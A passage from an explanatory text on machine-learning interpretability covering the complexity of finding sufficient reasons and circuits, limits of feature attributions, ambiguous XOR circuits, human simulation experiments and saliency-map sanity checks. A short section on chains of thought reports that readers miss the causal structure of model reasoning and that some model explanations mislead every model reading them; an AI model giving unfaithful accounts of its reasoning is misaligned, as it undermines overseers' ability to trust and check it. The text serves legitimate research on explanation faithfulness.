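An explanation can also be short because it covers only one decision. Suppose that a lender puts four yes-or-no questions to each applicant, counts yes as 1 and no as 0, and approves anyone who scores at least 4:

score = 3 × steady income + 2 × no missed payments + 1 × long-standing customer + 1 × home owner

An applicant who owns a home and is a long-standing customer, but has missed payments and has no steady income, scores 2, so the lender refuses the loan.

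A *sufficient reason* is a set of the applicant's answers that determines the outcome whatever the other answers are. "No steady income and missed payments" is a sufficient reason for this refusal, because the other two questions can add only 2 points. No single answer is enough. For example, someone with no steady income could still score 4 from the other three questions. The *minimum sufficient reason* therefore contains two answers. It is a faithful explanation that omits everything the refusal did not depend on, like the single condition in Rudin's refusal letter.

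With four questions, anyone can find it by trial and error. To check by brute force whether some answers are sufficient, a computer has to try every combination of the other answers, and each additional question doubles the work. A computer that tried a billion combinations a second would need about 13 days for 50 other answers and about 40 trillion years for 100.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that whether a faster method exists depends on the type of model. The paper compares decision trees, multilayer neural networks and *perceptrons*, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, as the lender's formula does.

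A computer can solve a problem in *polynomial time* if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in that class, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. Exchanging the yes and no answers of an NP-complete problem gives a *coNP-complete* problem. *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems are probably harder than both, and *#P-complete* problems involve counting solutions instead of finding one.

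| Question about a decision | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could changing at most k answers reverse it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Are these particular answers a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k answers? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
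| Given some of the answers, how many ways of filling in the rest bring approval? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Perceptrons allow a shortcut for finding sufficient reasons. The applicant lost 3 points for lacking a steady income and 2 for the missed payments, so a computer can take the answers in order of points lost, largest first, and stop when the remaining questions can no longer bring the score up to 4. This works because each answer adds or removes the same number of points whatever the other answers are. In a multilayer network, the effect of one answer can depend on all the others.

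In a decision tree, the answers along an applicant's path are always a sufficient reason for the decision, so a 20-level tree provides a faithful explanation of at most 20 answers without extra computation. But determining whether a given smaller number of answers, such as five, would have been enough is NP-complete. A model's decisions can therefore be easy to follow even when their shortest explanations are hard to find.

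Barceló and colleagues call one type of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if a computer can answer it with less work. They do not claim that this is the right definition, and it differs from interpretability in the narrow sense. For example, a computer could quickly find the minimum sufficient reason for a perceptron with a million inputs, but that reason might contain 400,000 input values. Their results concern how much computation it takes to get from an inspectable model to a short, faithful explanation. This search can be intractable even though the computer has the complete model from the start.

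### The cost of finding a circuit

Researchers who study the inside of a network do a similar search for *circuits*, which are sets of connected internal parts said to carry out a particular computation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse many versions of this problem for multilayer networks, which are also a component of language models. One version is to find a circuit of limited size that gives the same output as the whole network when the rest of the network is removed.

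Adolfi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that matches it on one given input is NP-complete. The problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to match on every possible input. They also prove that the smallest such circuit is hard to approximate, and that the problem stays hard for shallow networks. They think the gap between matching on one input and matching on all inputs partly explains why circuits that look faithful on test data often fail elsewhere.

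They also identify an easier goal, which is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would change it, though it may also contain many neurons that contribute nothing. One way to find it is to start with the whole network and delete neurons one at a time. If the output eventually changes, the neurons present just before the change form a quasi-minimal circuit, and the last neuron deleted is the one whose removal changes the output. For a network of 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 checks, even though there are about 10³⁰¹ possible sets of neurons.

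A widely used automated method for finding circuits similarly removes a component whenever this has little effect on the network's behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such a fast method is unlikely to find minimal circuits but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. If they are right, researchers should expect its circuits to contain surplus parts and to match the network less well on untested inputs.

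### Assumptions behind the hardness results

All these claims of difficulty rest on unproved assumptions. The basic one, which most computer scientists believe, is P ≠ NP, meaning that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-complete problems. This is enough to show that sufficient reasons are harder to find for multilayer networks than for perceptrons. To show that minimum sufficient reasons are harder to find for multilayer networks than for decision trees, Barceló and colleagues also assume that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly harder than NP. They show that deeper networks can be harder to explain than shallower ones, for example 36 layers compared with six, but their proof covers only networks with restricted weights and assumes that a hierarchy of problem classes called W(Maj) never collapses.

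Researchers elsewhere in computer science have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT requires exponential time. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted it with a computer-checked proof, described in complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published a separate refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Results that assumed the hypothesis can no longer rely on it. The classifications in the table do not depend on it. The finding by Adolfi and colleagues that shallow networks are no easier rests on an assumption about the problem class W[1]. The hypothesis would have implied that assumption, so the refutation removes one reason to believe it without proving it false.

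Even if every assumption is true, a problem that is hard in general may be manageable in the cases people care about. A hardness proof shows that no fast method works for every network, including networks built to be difficult, but it does not establish how hard the problem is for a particular trained network. Engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems with programs called *SAT solvers*, which exploit regularities in the problems. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the one-input version of the circuit problem can be translated for such programs, whereas the all-inputs version probably cannot.

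Users may also not need the best possible explanation. A refusal letter that gives seven true and sufficient answers is useful even if five would have been enough. Adolfi and colleagues add that the internal structure of trained networks might make circuits easy to find, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Their proofs are a reason to distrust any fast, general method said to find the smallest faithful circuit every time, but not a reason to stop looking for circuits.

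### What feature attributions cannot reveal

Researchers can also explain a decision quickly by scoring each input feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a popular group of scoring methods can fail at the questions people most often use them to answer. These include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which compare the model's output for an applicant with its output for a *baseline*, such as the average applicant or an input of all zeros.

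These methods have two properties that users generally want. A method is *complete* if the scores for an applicant add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and the average baseline output. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same score it would get if its function were the whole model.

The problem appears even in a model with one feature. Suppose that two lenders score applicants by income alone, measured in tens of thousands. The first lender's score is 2 × income. The second lender runs a scheme for people on modest incomes, so its score rises by 4 points for each 10,000 up to an income of 30,000, then falls at the same rate. An applicant who earns 40,000 scores 8 with both lenders (2 × 4 and 12 − 4). With a baseline of zero income, completeness requires the attribution for income to be 8 in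 both cases. But if the applicant's income rises to 41,000, the first lender's score rises to 8.2 and the second's falls to 7.6.

The attribution is correct in both cases, because income added 8 points compared with an income of zero. But it doesn't show what would happen if the applicant earned slightly more. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a positive score is not in itself a reason to increase the feature, and that a score near zero doesn't prove the feature has no effect, although people often read scores in these ways.

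Their theorem extends this to models with many features. Imagine a user who applies any fixed rule to an attribution in order to decide whether raising a feature would raise the output. Let the *sensitivity* and *specificity* of the rule be the lowest rates at which it gives the right answer for models where the output rises and for models where it falls. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. The proof constructs a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution, so any rule based on the attribution gives the same answer for both.

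The theorem requires the baseline to include values outside the small range the user is asking about. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave differently outside that range, as ordinary neural networks are. The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. The gradient measures how steeply the output changes at the applicant's own values. It ignores the baseline, so it also gives the right answer for very small changes.

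Bilodeau and colleagues also studied typical cases, because a worst-case theorem might matter little if the models it describes were rare. For a family of simple curves with randomly chosen coefficients, they proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and changed one feature at a time to measure how the output responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method performed about as well as chance.

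They propose querying the model directly instead. Rerunning either lender's model with an income of 41,000 answers the applicant's question without any attribution. This requires submitting new inputs but not access to the parameters, so people can still get faithful answers to specific questions about a closed model.

Features that depend on each other cause a different problem. Suppose that a model adds a point only if an applicant has both a job and a bank account. Removing either one removes the whole point, so it seems that each should get a score of 1, but those scores add up to 2 when the model added only one point. A single score for the pair avoids the contradiction. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for separate features cannot capture some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can.

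Correlated features also make rankings unstable. A lender's records might include both monthly and annual pay, which carry the same information. One training run could then produce a model that relies on monthly pay, and another could produce an equally accurate model that relies on annual pay. A faithful ranking would change between the two models, a stable ranking would stay the same, and a complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete under such conditions, and includes a version of the proof checked in the proof language Lean. The instability is harmless to an applicant refused by one model, because only that model made the decision. It matters more to an auditor who wants one account of how a lender makes decisions when the lender retrains its model every month.

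### Different mechanisms with the same outputs

The two lenders' models give different scores for most incomes, so anyone who could test enough incomes could tell them apart. But two different mechanisms can also agree on every possible input, as the two programs for adding up whole numbers do. A standard example in research on neural networks is XOR, a function of two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One method, "at least one but not both", checks whether a or b is 1 and whether they are not both 1, then gives 1 if both checks succeed. Another, "one without the other", checks whether only a is 1 and whether only b is 1, then gives 1 if either check succeeds.

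| a, b | At least one | Not both | Output | a without b | b without a | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods give the same output on all four possible inputs, so more input-output data could never show which one a machine uses, but intervening on the intermediate steps could. When both inputs are 1, the output is normally 0. If the machine uses "one without the other", forcing the step "a without b" to 1 changes the output to 1. If it uses "at least one but not both", forcing "at least one" to 1 changes nothing, because it was already 1, and forcing "not both" to 1 changes the output to 1. The two methods produce different patterns of effects, so someone who knows where the steps are can distinguish them.

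The steps of a neural network's computation are not labelled. Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively and found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit could be read as logical steps in more than 500 consistent ways. The researchers also tested the two methods in the table by changing internal states and checking whether the output changed as each method predicted. Both methods' predictions were always correct, and the researchers found 159 different ways of matching the methods to the network's neurons.

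The researchers repeated the search with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of readings based on circuits rose with the size of the network, from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

This is partly because researchers choose which activations count as a 1. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "at least one" if any value above 0 counts as a 1, and "both" if only 2 counts. These readings do not conflict, since the neuron carries both pieces of information. They would conflict only if someone claimed that the rest of the network used one and ignored the other. Researchers could test that claim by changing the neuron's value from 1 to 2.

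The 85 circuits also conflict less than they seem to. Each is sufficient by itself, but that does not show that the complete network relied on it alone. Removing everything else and comparing outputs tests behavioural faithfulness, even though the removal takes place inside the network. Some stricter criteria do not single out one circuit either. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that a circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal by a widely used set of definitions while a smaller circuit meets the same definitions.

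Sometimes the ambiguity comes from the choice of inputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data mentions no men except doctors, and in which all the doctors are male. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words in Spanish could represent "doctor" or "male", and the training data could not show which. If it represents "doctor", the model is biased. A sentence about a man who is not a doctor would help to decide. Lee and colleagues therefore want explanations to make falsifiable predictions, including about inputs unlike those that suggested the explanations.

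New inputs and better interventions would eliminate many competing explanations, but the XOR experiment gives no reason to expect that exactly one would remain. This counts against Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that each network has a single ideal explanation at the algorithmic level. Their requirement that explanations compress what they describe would not favor either of the two XOR methods, since each uses two intermediate checks and one step to combine them. The network still had one set of parameters and one set of activations for each input, so there is a fact about what it did. But more than one algorithm may correctly summarize those facts, in which case the phrase "the actual mechanism" is too specific.

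How much it matters that several algorithms can fit the same model depends on the question. Any correct account of the original loan formula will show that it ignores employment history and that one fewer missed payment would have led to approval. These facts depend only on how outputs vary with inputs, so an applicant can get a definite answer regardless of how many algorithms fit. But an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour from a network needs to know about the network's internal steps, because disabling one circuit that can produce the behaviour may change nothing if another circuit can produce it too.

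## Experiments on what people can follow

The hardness results in the previous section concern computers. To measure what people can follow, researchers usually use *forward simulation*, a test in which participants predict a system's output. Participants see the whole model in some experiments and only an explanation of it in others. The score reflects what they can do, not whether they feel they understand.

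### Running a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work through three models each: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. A *logistic regression* adds up weighted inputs, as the lender's formula does, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A result of 0.5 or more meant "yes". Participants saw the tree as a flow chart, the logistic regression as a worksheet with blanks to fill in, and the network as a similar worksheet for each node, with three nodes in a hidden layer. They needed only arithmetic and a calculator.

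The models classified invented data with two, three or five inputs, labelled only with letters so that participants couldn't rely on background knowledge. Participants first worked out a model's answer for one set of input values, then had to give the new answer after the values changed slightly. Their earlier calculations stayed on the screen, but there were no blanks for redoing them. This second task resembles a loan applicant asking how one fewer missed payment would have affected the decision. The researchers chose the values so that guessing would be right half the time on each task, and so that always answering "no change" would be right half the time on the second.

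The table gives the share of correct answers among the 930 participants who passed a check on simple addition and said they had tried properly.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The network's 54% on changed inputs was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and its 60% on the original inputs was better than chance but still low. If everyone who could not work out an answer guessed, about 20% of participants could work through the network and about 54% could work through the tree. These figures are rough, because a wrong calculation can still land on the correct side of 0.5. The network was completely inspectable, since every weight was on the page, but most people could not follow it.

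Slack and colleagues also wanted a measure of difficulty that would apply to any type of model, so they counted the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input, including arithmetic, comparisons and looking up values. In one of their trees, an input that passed through five branches took 17 operations, and one that passed through ten took 32. The count therefore applies to a particular decision, and two applicants assessed by the same tree can have different counts.

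Participants took longer on both tasks as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a network. They were much quicker with the changed inputs, which suggests that they reasoned from their earlier work instead of running the whole model again.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The paper's abstract reports that accuracy falls as operations increase, but the results show this clearly only for decision trees. The regressions and the networks each covered a narrow range of operation counts, and the two ranges did not overlap, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more operations from the effect of a different kind of model. The suggestion that people struggle beyond about 100 operations has the same weakness, because only networks were that large. In an earlier series of six studies with 900 participants, which Slack and colleagues cite, more complicated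 sets of written rules took people longer but had no significant effect on accuracy. People may compensate for complexity by taking more time, at least up to a point.

Besides the amount of work, the arrangement of a solution affects how easy people find it to follow. Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Interpretability*, showed 73 people pairs of solutions to a puzzle in which items of different sizes have to fit into bins. Both solutions packed the same total, and participants chose the one they found easier to understand. They preferred solutions with items and bins sorted by size, simple contents in each bin, and a layout close to what a simple rule of thumb would produce. A computer could use such preferences to choose among equally good answers. But the experiment didn't test whether participants actually understood the preferred solutions better, and later experiments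 in this section give reasons to distinguish how easy people find a solution from how well they understand it.

### Seeing a model's coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, separated what people can see from what they can follow. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, and published their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The simplest version was:

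price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A second version used eight features, adding details such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. For both the two-feature and eight-feature versions, one group of participants saw the coefficients (the numbers that multiply each feature) and another saw only the model's prediction. A fifth group had no model.

Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers also chose apartments for which the two versions of the model gave the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Differences between the four groups on these apartments therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model, rather than from its accuracy or predictions.

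The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After practising on ten apartments, they were shown twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the sale price themselves. The table shows the average results for the first ten of the twelve, which had ordinary layouts.

| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and model's | Error in estimating the sale price |
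|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

When the model had two features, people who saw its coefficients guessed its predictions much more accurately than people who did not. With eight features, seeing the coefficients brought no such benefit, and the people who saw them guessed least accurately of the four groups. Their errors were twice as large as those of people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients, although both groups had complete access to their model. The comparison that singles out the eight-feature group with visible coefficients was not among the planned hypotheses, but the same pattern appeared in the second experiment.

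Being able to predict the model did not change how people used it. The researchers had expected participants to stay closer to the predictions of the visible two-feature model than to those of the hidden eight-feature one, but found no significant difference. All four groups did better than people without a model, but would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch the model's mistakes. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model values it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom and does not account for the odd layout. The four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The effect was statistically significant but small, with visibility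 accounting for just under 1% of the variation in how far people departed from the model. For the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then looked for an explanation in a second experiment, with 750 people. They divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused participants, and the results closely matched those of the first experiment. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and then had a chance to revise. The researchers divided the change in each person's estimate by the gap between the first estimate and the model's prediction. Someone who started at $800,000, saw a prediction of $1,000,000 and settled on $900,000 would score 0.5. The visible two-feature model again had no more influence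 than the hidden eight-feature one, but this time people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

One possible reason was that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself, and making an estimate first had forced them to look at it. Another was *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, participants' guesses of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they gave their final estimates, so people who could simulate the model well would have been looking at a number that was too high.

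The fourth experiment tested the first idea with 800 new participants and only the two-feature model. It left out the guessing step, which removed that source of anchoring. Half the participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't see the message, people shown the coefficients were again worse at correcting two inflated prices. Participants who saw it corrected the prices more, and showing them the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

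This result is consistent with information overload, and it shows that the harm from visible coefficients does not depend on anchoring to a guess of the model's output, but it does not establish overload as the cause. The message told people exactly what to look for, which could have helped those who trusted the formula too much as well as those distracted by it. The researchers did not measure attention directly.

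The coefficients were very useful to the researchers, who designed the misleading apartments by looking at the formula and noticing how much an extra bathroom added to the predicted price. They point out that this would have been much harder with a hidden model. Disclosing the coefficients can therefore help an auditor who has time to search for weaknesses, even though it gets in the way of someone making a quick decision.

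### Correct explanations and correct understanding

Everything participants saw of the models in those experiments was true. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an explanation is partly wrong by varying its faithfulness while keeping its appearance the same.

The researchers showed wavy lines to 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each line in class A or class B. There was no AI. The researchers had made each line by adding one bump to a random curve, and the class depended on whether that bump went up (class A) or down (class B). The random curve had bumps of about the same size, so the added one was hard to pick out. A heat map, in the style of a feature attribution, highlighted the part of the line that had supposedly decided the class.

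In four groups, the highlighted region covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true one. In the 55% group, the region had the usual size and colour but was shifted so that nearly half of it lay over an irrelevant part of the line. Each person practised on 20 lines, learning the right answer after each, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

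| Correctness of the explanation | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data are consistent with both no loss and a loss of nearly 15 points. An explanation may therefore stop being useful well before it is mostly wrong, but four levels are too few to show where this happens.

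The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 80% of the test lines, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. Less faithful explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

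Since the researchers set the correctness of each explanation themselves, they could measure understanding separately from correctness. More than half of the participants given a completely faithful explanation scored below 80% accuracy. Part of the reason is that the heat map, like the lender's sentence about missed payments, was correct but incomplete. Even when it marked exactly the right region, participants still had to discover that upward and downward bumps meant different classes.

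People who predicted accurately did not always describe the rule correctly. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct explanations, 12 described the right rule, nine described a wrong one and two described none. Some of the nine may have found a method that worked without knowing why. Others may have learned the rule but been unable to put it into words, because abstract shapes are hard to describe. In the group given explanations with 85% correctness, 17 people described the right rule, but only eight of them reached 80% accuracy in their predictions. Baer and colleagues caution that a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct description without showing full understanding.

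The experiment had no group without an explanation. It therefore cannot show whether the worst explanations actively misled people or were simply no help.

### Whether readers notice an unfaithful explanation

After the test, participants also rated how well they understood the AI. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how it worked. At 70% and 55% correctness, 40% and 37% still agreed, although accuracy in those groups was close to guessing. People who gave higher ratings tended to predict somewhat better when the explanations were fully correct, but this link mostly disappeared in the other groups, where people most needed a warning. Participants had also received feedback on 20 practice lines, whereas someone who gets a single refusal letter has no such chance to discover that its explanation does not work.

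In some earlier experiments reviewed by Baer and colleagues, even incorrect explanations increased people's trust in an AI, while in others nonsensical explanations reduced it. When people identified birds with an AI's help, incorrect explanations made them less accurate, especially if they were not experts. Experts may notice a false explanation because it conflicts with what they know about birds, but they would miss one that fits that knowledge and misdescribes how the AI reached a right answer.

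People also misread true explanations by inferring more than the explanations contain. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning, showing them several kinds of explanation for how an AI scored applications for a higher credit limit. One participant saw a feature attribution with three negative scores and concluded that the applicant needed to increase those three features. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this kind of inference is unreliable. Showing people several explanations side by side did not reliably help. Some took a second explanation as confirmation of what they had wrongly inferred from the first.

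A larger experiment with 316 people then measured how common such mistakes were. Some participants saw feature attributions, and others saw curves showing how one applicant's score would change as a single feature varied. They answered ten questions, only four of which could be answered from the explanation. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". Some participants had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. Among them, those who saw feature attributions answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. Those who saw the curves recognised 16.4% of the unanswerable ones.

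The researchers also built a chatbot that told people when an explanation could not answer their question, then offered an explanation that could. In a test without the chatbot, people who had practised with it recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions about feature attributions and 60.6% of those about curves. Their accuracy on the answerable questions rose too, so they were not just answering "cannot tell" to everything. Readers can therefore learn some of an explanation's limits in a few minutes, but they seldom notice them without help.

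Less is known about how well people judge text written by language models, such as chains of thought. *State over Tokens* (2025), a paper on the role of such text, cites another 2025 study in which human readers failed to identify the causal relations in how a model generated its reasoning. A reader may assume that a conclusion depends on the sentence before it, but the model could have produced the same conclusion without that sentence.

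Most tests of chains of thought judge whether a whole response is faithful, so they don't show whether readers can pick out the steps that mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) addresses this by comparing how important individual steps seem with how important they actually are. Other researchers use language models as the readers, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that about 7% of explanations from leading models misled every model that read them. Such results are easy to collect, but the explanations that convince a language model may differ from those that convince a person.

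### Objections to the experiments

Most of the participants were members of the public, and many worked for a few dollars. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that data scientists or specialists might behave differently. Loan applicants are members of the public too, so these experiments are a reasonable guide to what a refusal letter can achieve, but a poor guide to what a trained auditor could do in a month. But a study cited by Xuan and colleagues found that even data scientists widely misused tools for explaining models.

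Training was also short. The median participant in the experiment with wavy lines finished in about twelve minutes, and people estimating apartment prices practised on ten apartments at most. Someone who used the same model every day might learn to follow it much better. There was some sign of this in a pilot for the third apartment experiment, where people who could see the two-feature formula began making estimates close to the model's before they saw its prediction, apparently because they had learned the formula from earlier examples. Practice will probably help most with models small enough to remember, and it is less clear that it would help with a model that has hundreds of coefficients.

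Forward simulation has a more basic limitation because prediction is only one part of understanding. A person can understand a procedure and still make an arithmetic mistake, so a low score does not always mean that they failed to follow the model. A high score can come from a shortcut, like the rule about job changes that agreed with the lender's formula on nearly every applicant. Prediction scores on ordinary cases therefore test whether a person's idea of the system is behaviourally faithful. To test whether it is mechanistically faithful, researchers need unusual cases on which the possible rules give different predictions, or direct questions about the rule. The nine participants who predicted well but described the wrong pattern show why a single measure is not enough.

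People can also understand a model better without making better decisions. The visible two-feature apartment model was the easiest to predict, yet in the first experiment the four groups with a model did not differ significantly in how well they estimated prices. This result does not support a regulator's requiring readable models to improve decisions, but it does not count against requiring them so that people can check for a forbidden criterion, such as race.

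### From small models to large ones

The models in these experiments were tiny compared with those now in use. Slack and colleagues had planned to include data with ten inputs, but dropped it because pilot participants were already taking too long. Reading the parameters of a billion-parameter language model at one per second would take about 32 years. Running the model by hand, at one calculation per second, would take about twice as long and produce only one piece of a word.

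Some of the results carry over to large systems. If most people cannot run a network with a few nodes even with every number in front of them, publishing the parameters of a much larger network will not let them run that one by hand. The difference in size is too great for extra training to help. Partial disclosure needs testing as well, because the apartment experiments show that even eight visible coefficients can be too many to help.

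The positive results are harder to extend. People who could follow a two-feature formula may not be able to follow a short explanation of a language model, which has to leave out nearly everything the model does. Researchers could measure how well readers of such an explanation predict the model's answers, however large the model is. But they could not repeat the wavy-line experiment in the same way, because it depended on knowing the true rule and controlling exactly how much of the explanation was wrong. Without an independent account of the mechanism, they could not tell from the predictions whether an explanation was faithful. Readers might predict well from a false explanation that happened to fit the test cases, or badly from a faithful one they could not use.

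## Tests of explanation methods where the true mechanism is known

Checking directly whether an explanation is faithful requires a correct account of the mechanism, which nobody has for most trained models. Researchers get around this in two main ways. They can build a system around a mechanism they chose, so they know the right answer in advance. Or they can destroy what a network has learned and check whether the explanation changes, because an explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned.

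### Calculating a feature attribution

Many of these tests concern feature attributions. To see how two common methods produce them, suppose a lender's model uses only two facts about an applicant, whether they have a job and whether they have savings.

| Job | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 |
| Yes | No | 5 |
| No | Yes | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 10 |

An applicant with both scores 10. LIME, a method from 2016, explains this score by imitating the model in the neighbourhood of the applicant, as Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes. It takes five steps:

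1. Make altered copies of the applicant by removing the job, the savings or both.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more it resembles the real applicant.
4. Fit a simple formula to the scores, with the heavier copies counting for more.
5. Read the numbers that multiply each feature in the formula.

If the copy with neither feature gets almost no weight, the best formula is −2 + 7 × job + 5 × savings, which gives the other three scores exactly. If all four rows get equal weight, the best formula is 1 + 5 × job + 3 × savings, which is off by one point on every score. The job therefore gets an attribution of 7 or 5, depending on a setting the user chooses.

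The *Shapley value* comes from a 1953 method for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution when the features are added one at a time, in every possible order.

| Order | Job adds | Savings add |
|---|---|---|
| Job first | 5 − 2 = 3 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Savings first | 10 − 3 = 7 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

The two averages add up to 8, the difference between the applicant's score and the score with neither feature. With many features there are too many combinations to run, so SHAP and similar methods usually estimate the averages.

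An applicant who lost the job would lose 7 points, although the job's Shapley value is 5. Neither number is a mistake, but they measure different things, so even complete knowledge of a model does not settle which attribution is correct. The tests below mostly check for cruder failures, such as an explanation that would be the same whatever the network had learned.

### Scrambling the weights

For images, an attribution is usually a *saliency map*, a heat map laid over the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network that recognised objects in photographs and replaced its parameters with random numbers, one block of layers at a time from the output back to the input, until nothing it had learned was left. At each stage they compared the new saliency maps with the originals.

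Plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, a coarser method that uses one of the network's last layers. Guided Backprop, which calculates a gradient but discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, produced practically the same map throughout, as did a combination of Guided Backprop and GradCAM. The maps from these last two methods therefore did not show what the network had learned about birds.

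Integrated Gradients scores lost their correlation with the original scores almost as soon as the top layers became random, because positive and negative values changed places. But the outline of the bird remained visible. The method multiplies a gradient by the input (or its difference from a baseline), so the picture shows through even when the gradient is noise. Someone judging the map by eye could easily miss the change.

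In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks could do this only by memorising, and on new images they did no better than guessing. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had been the reason for the answer. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps.

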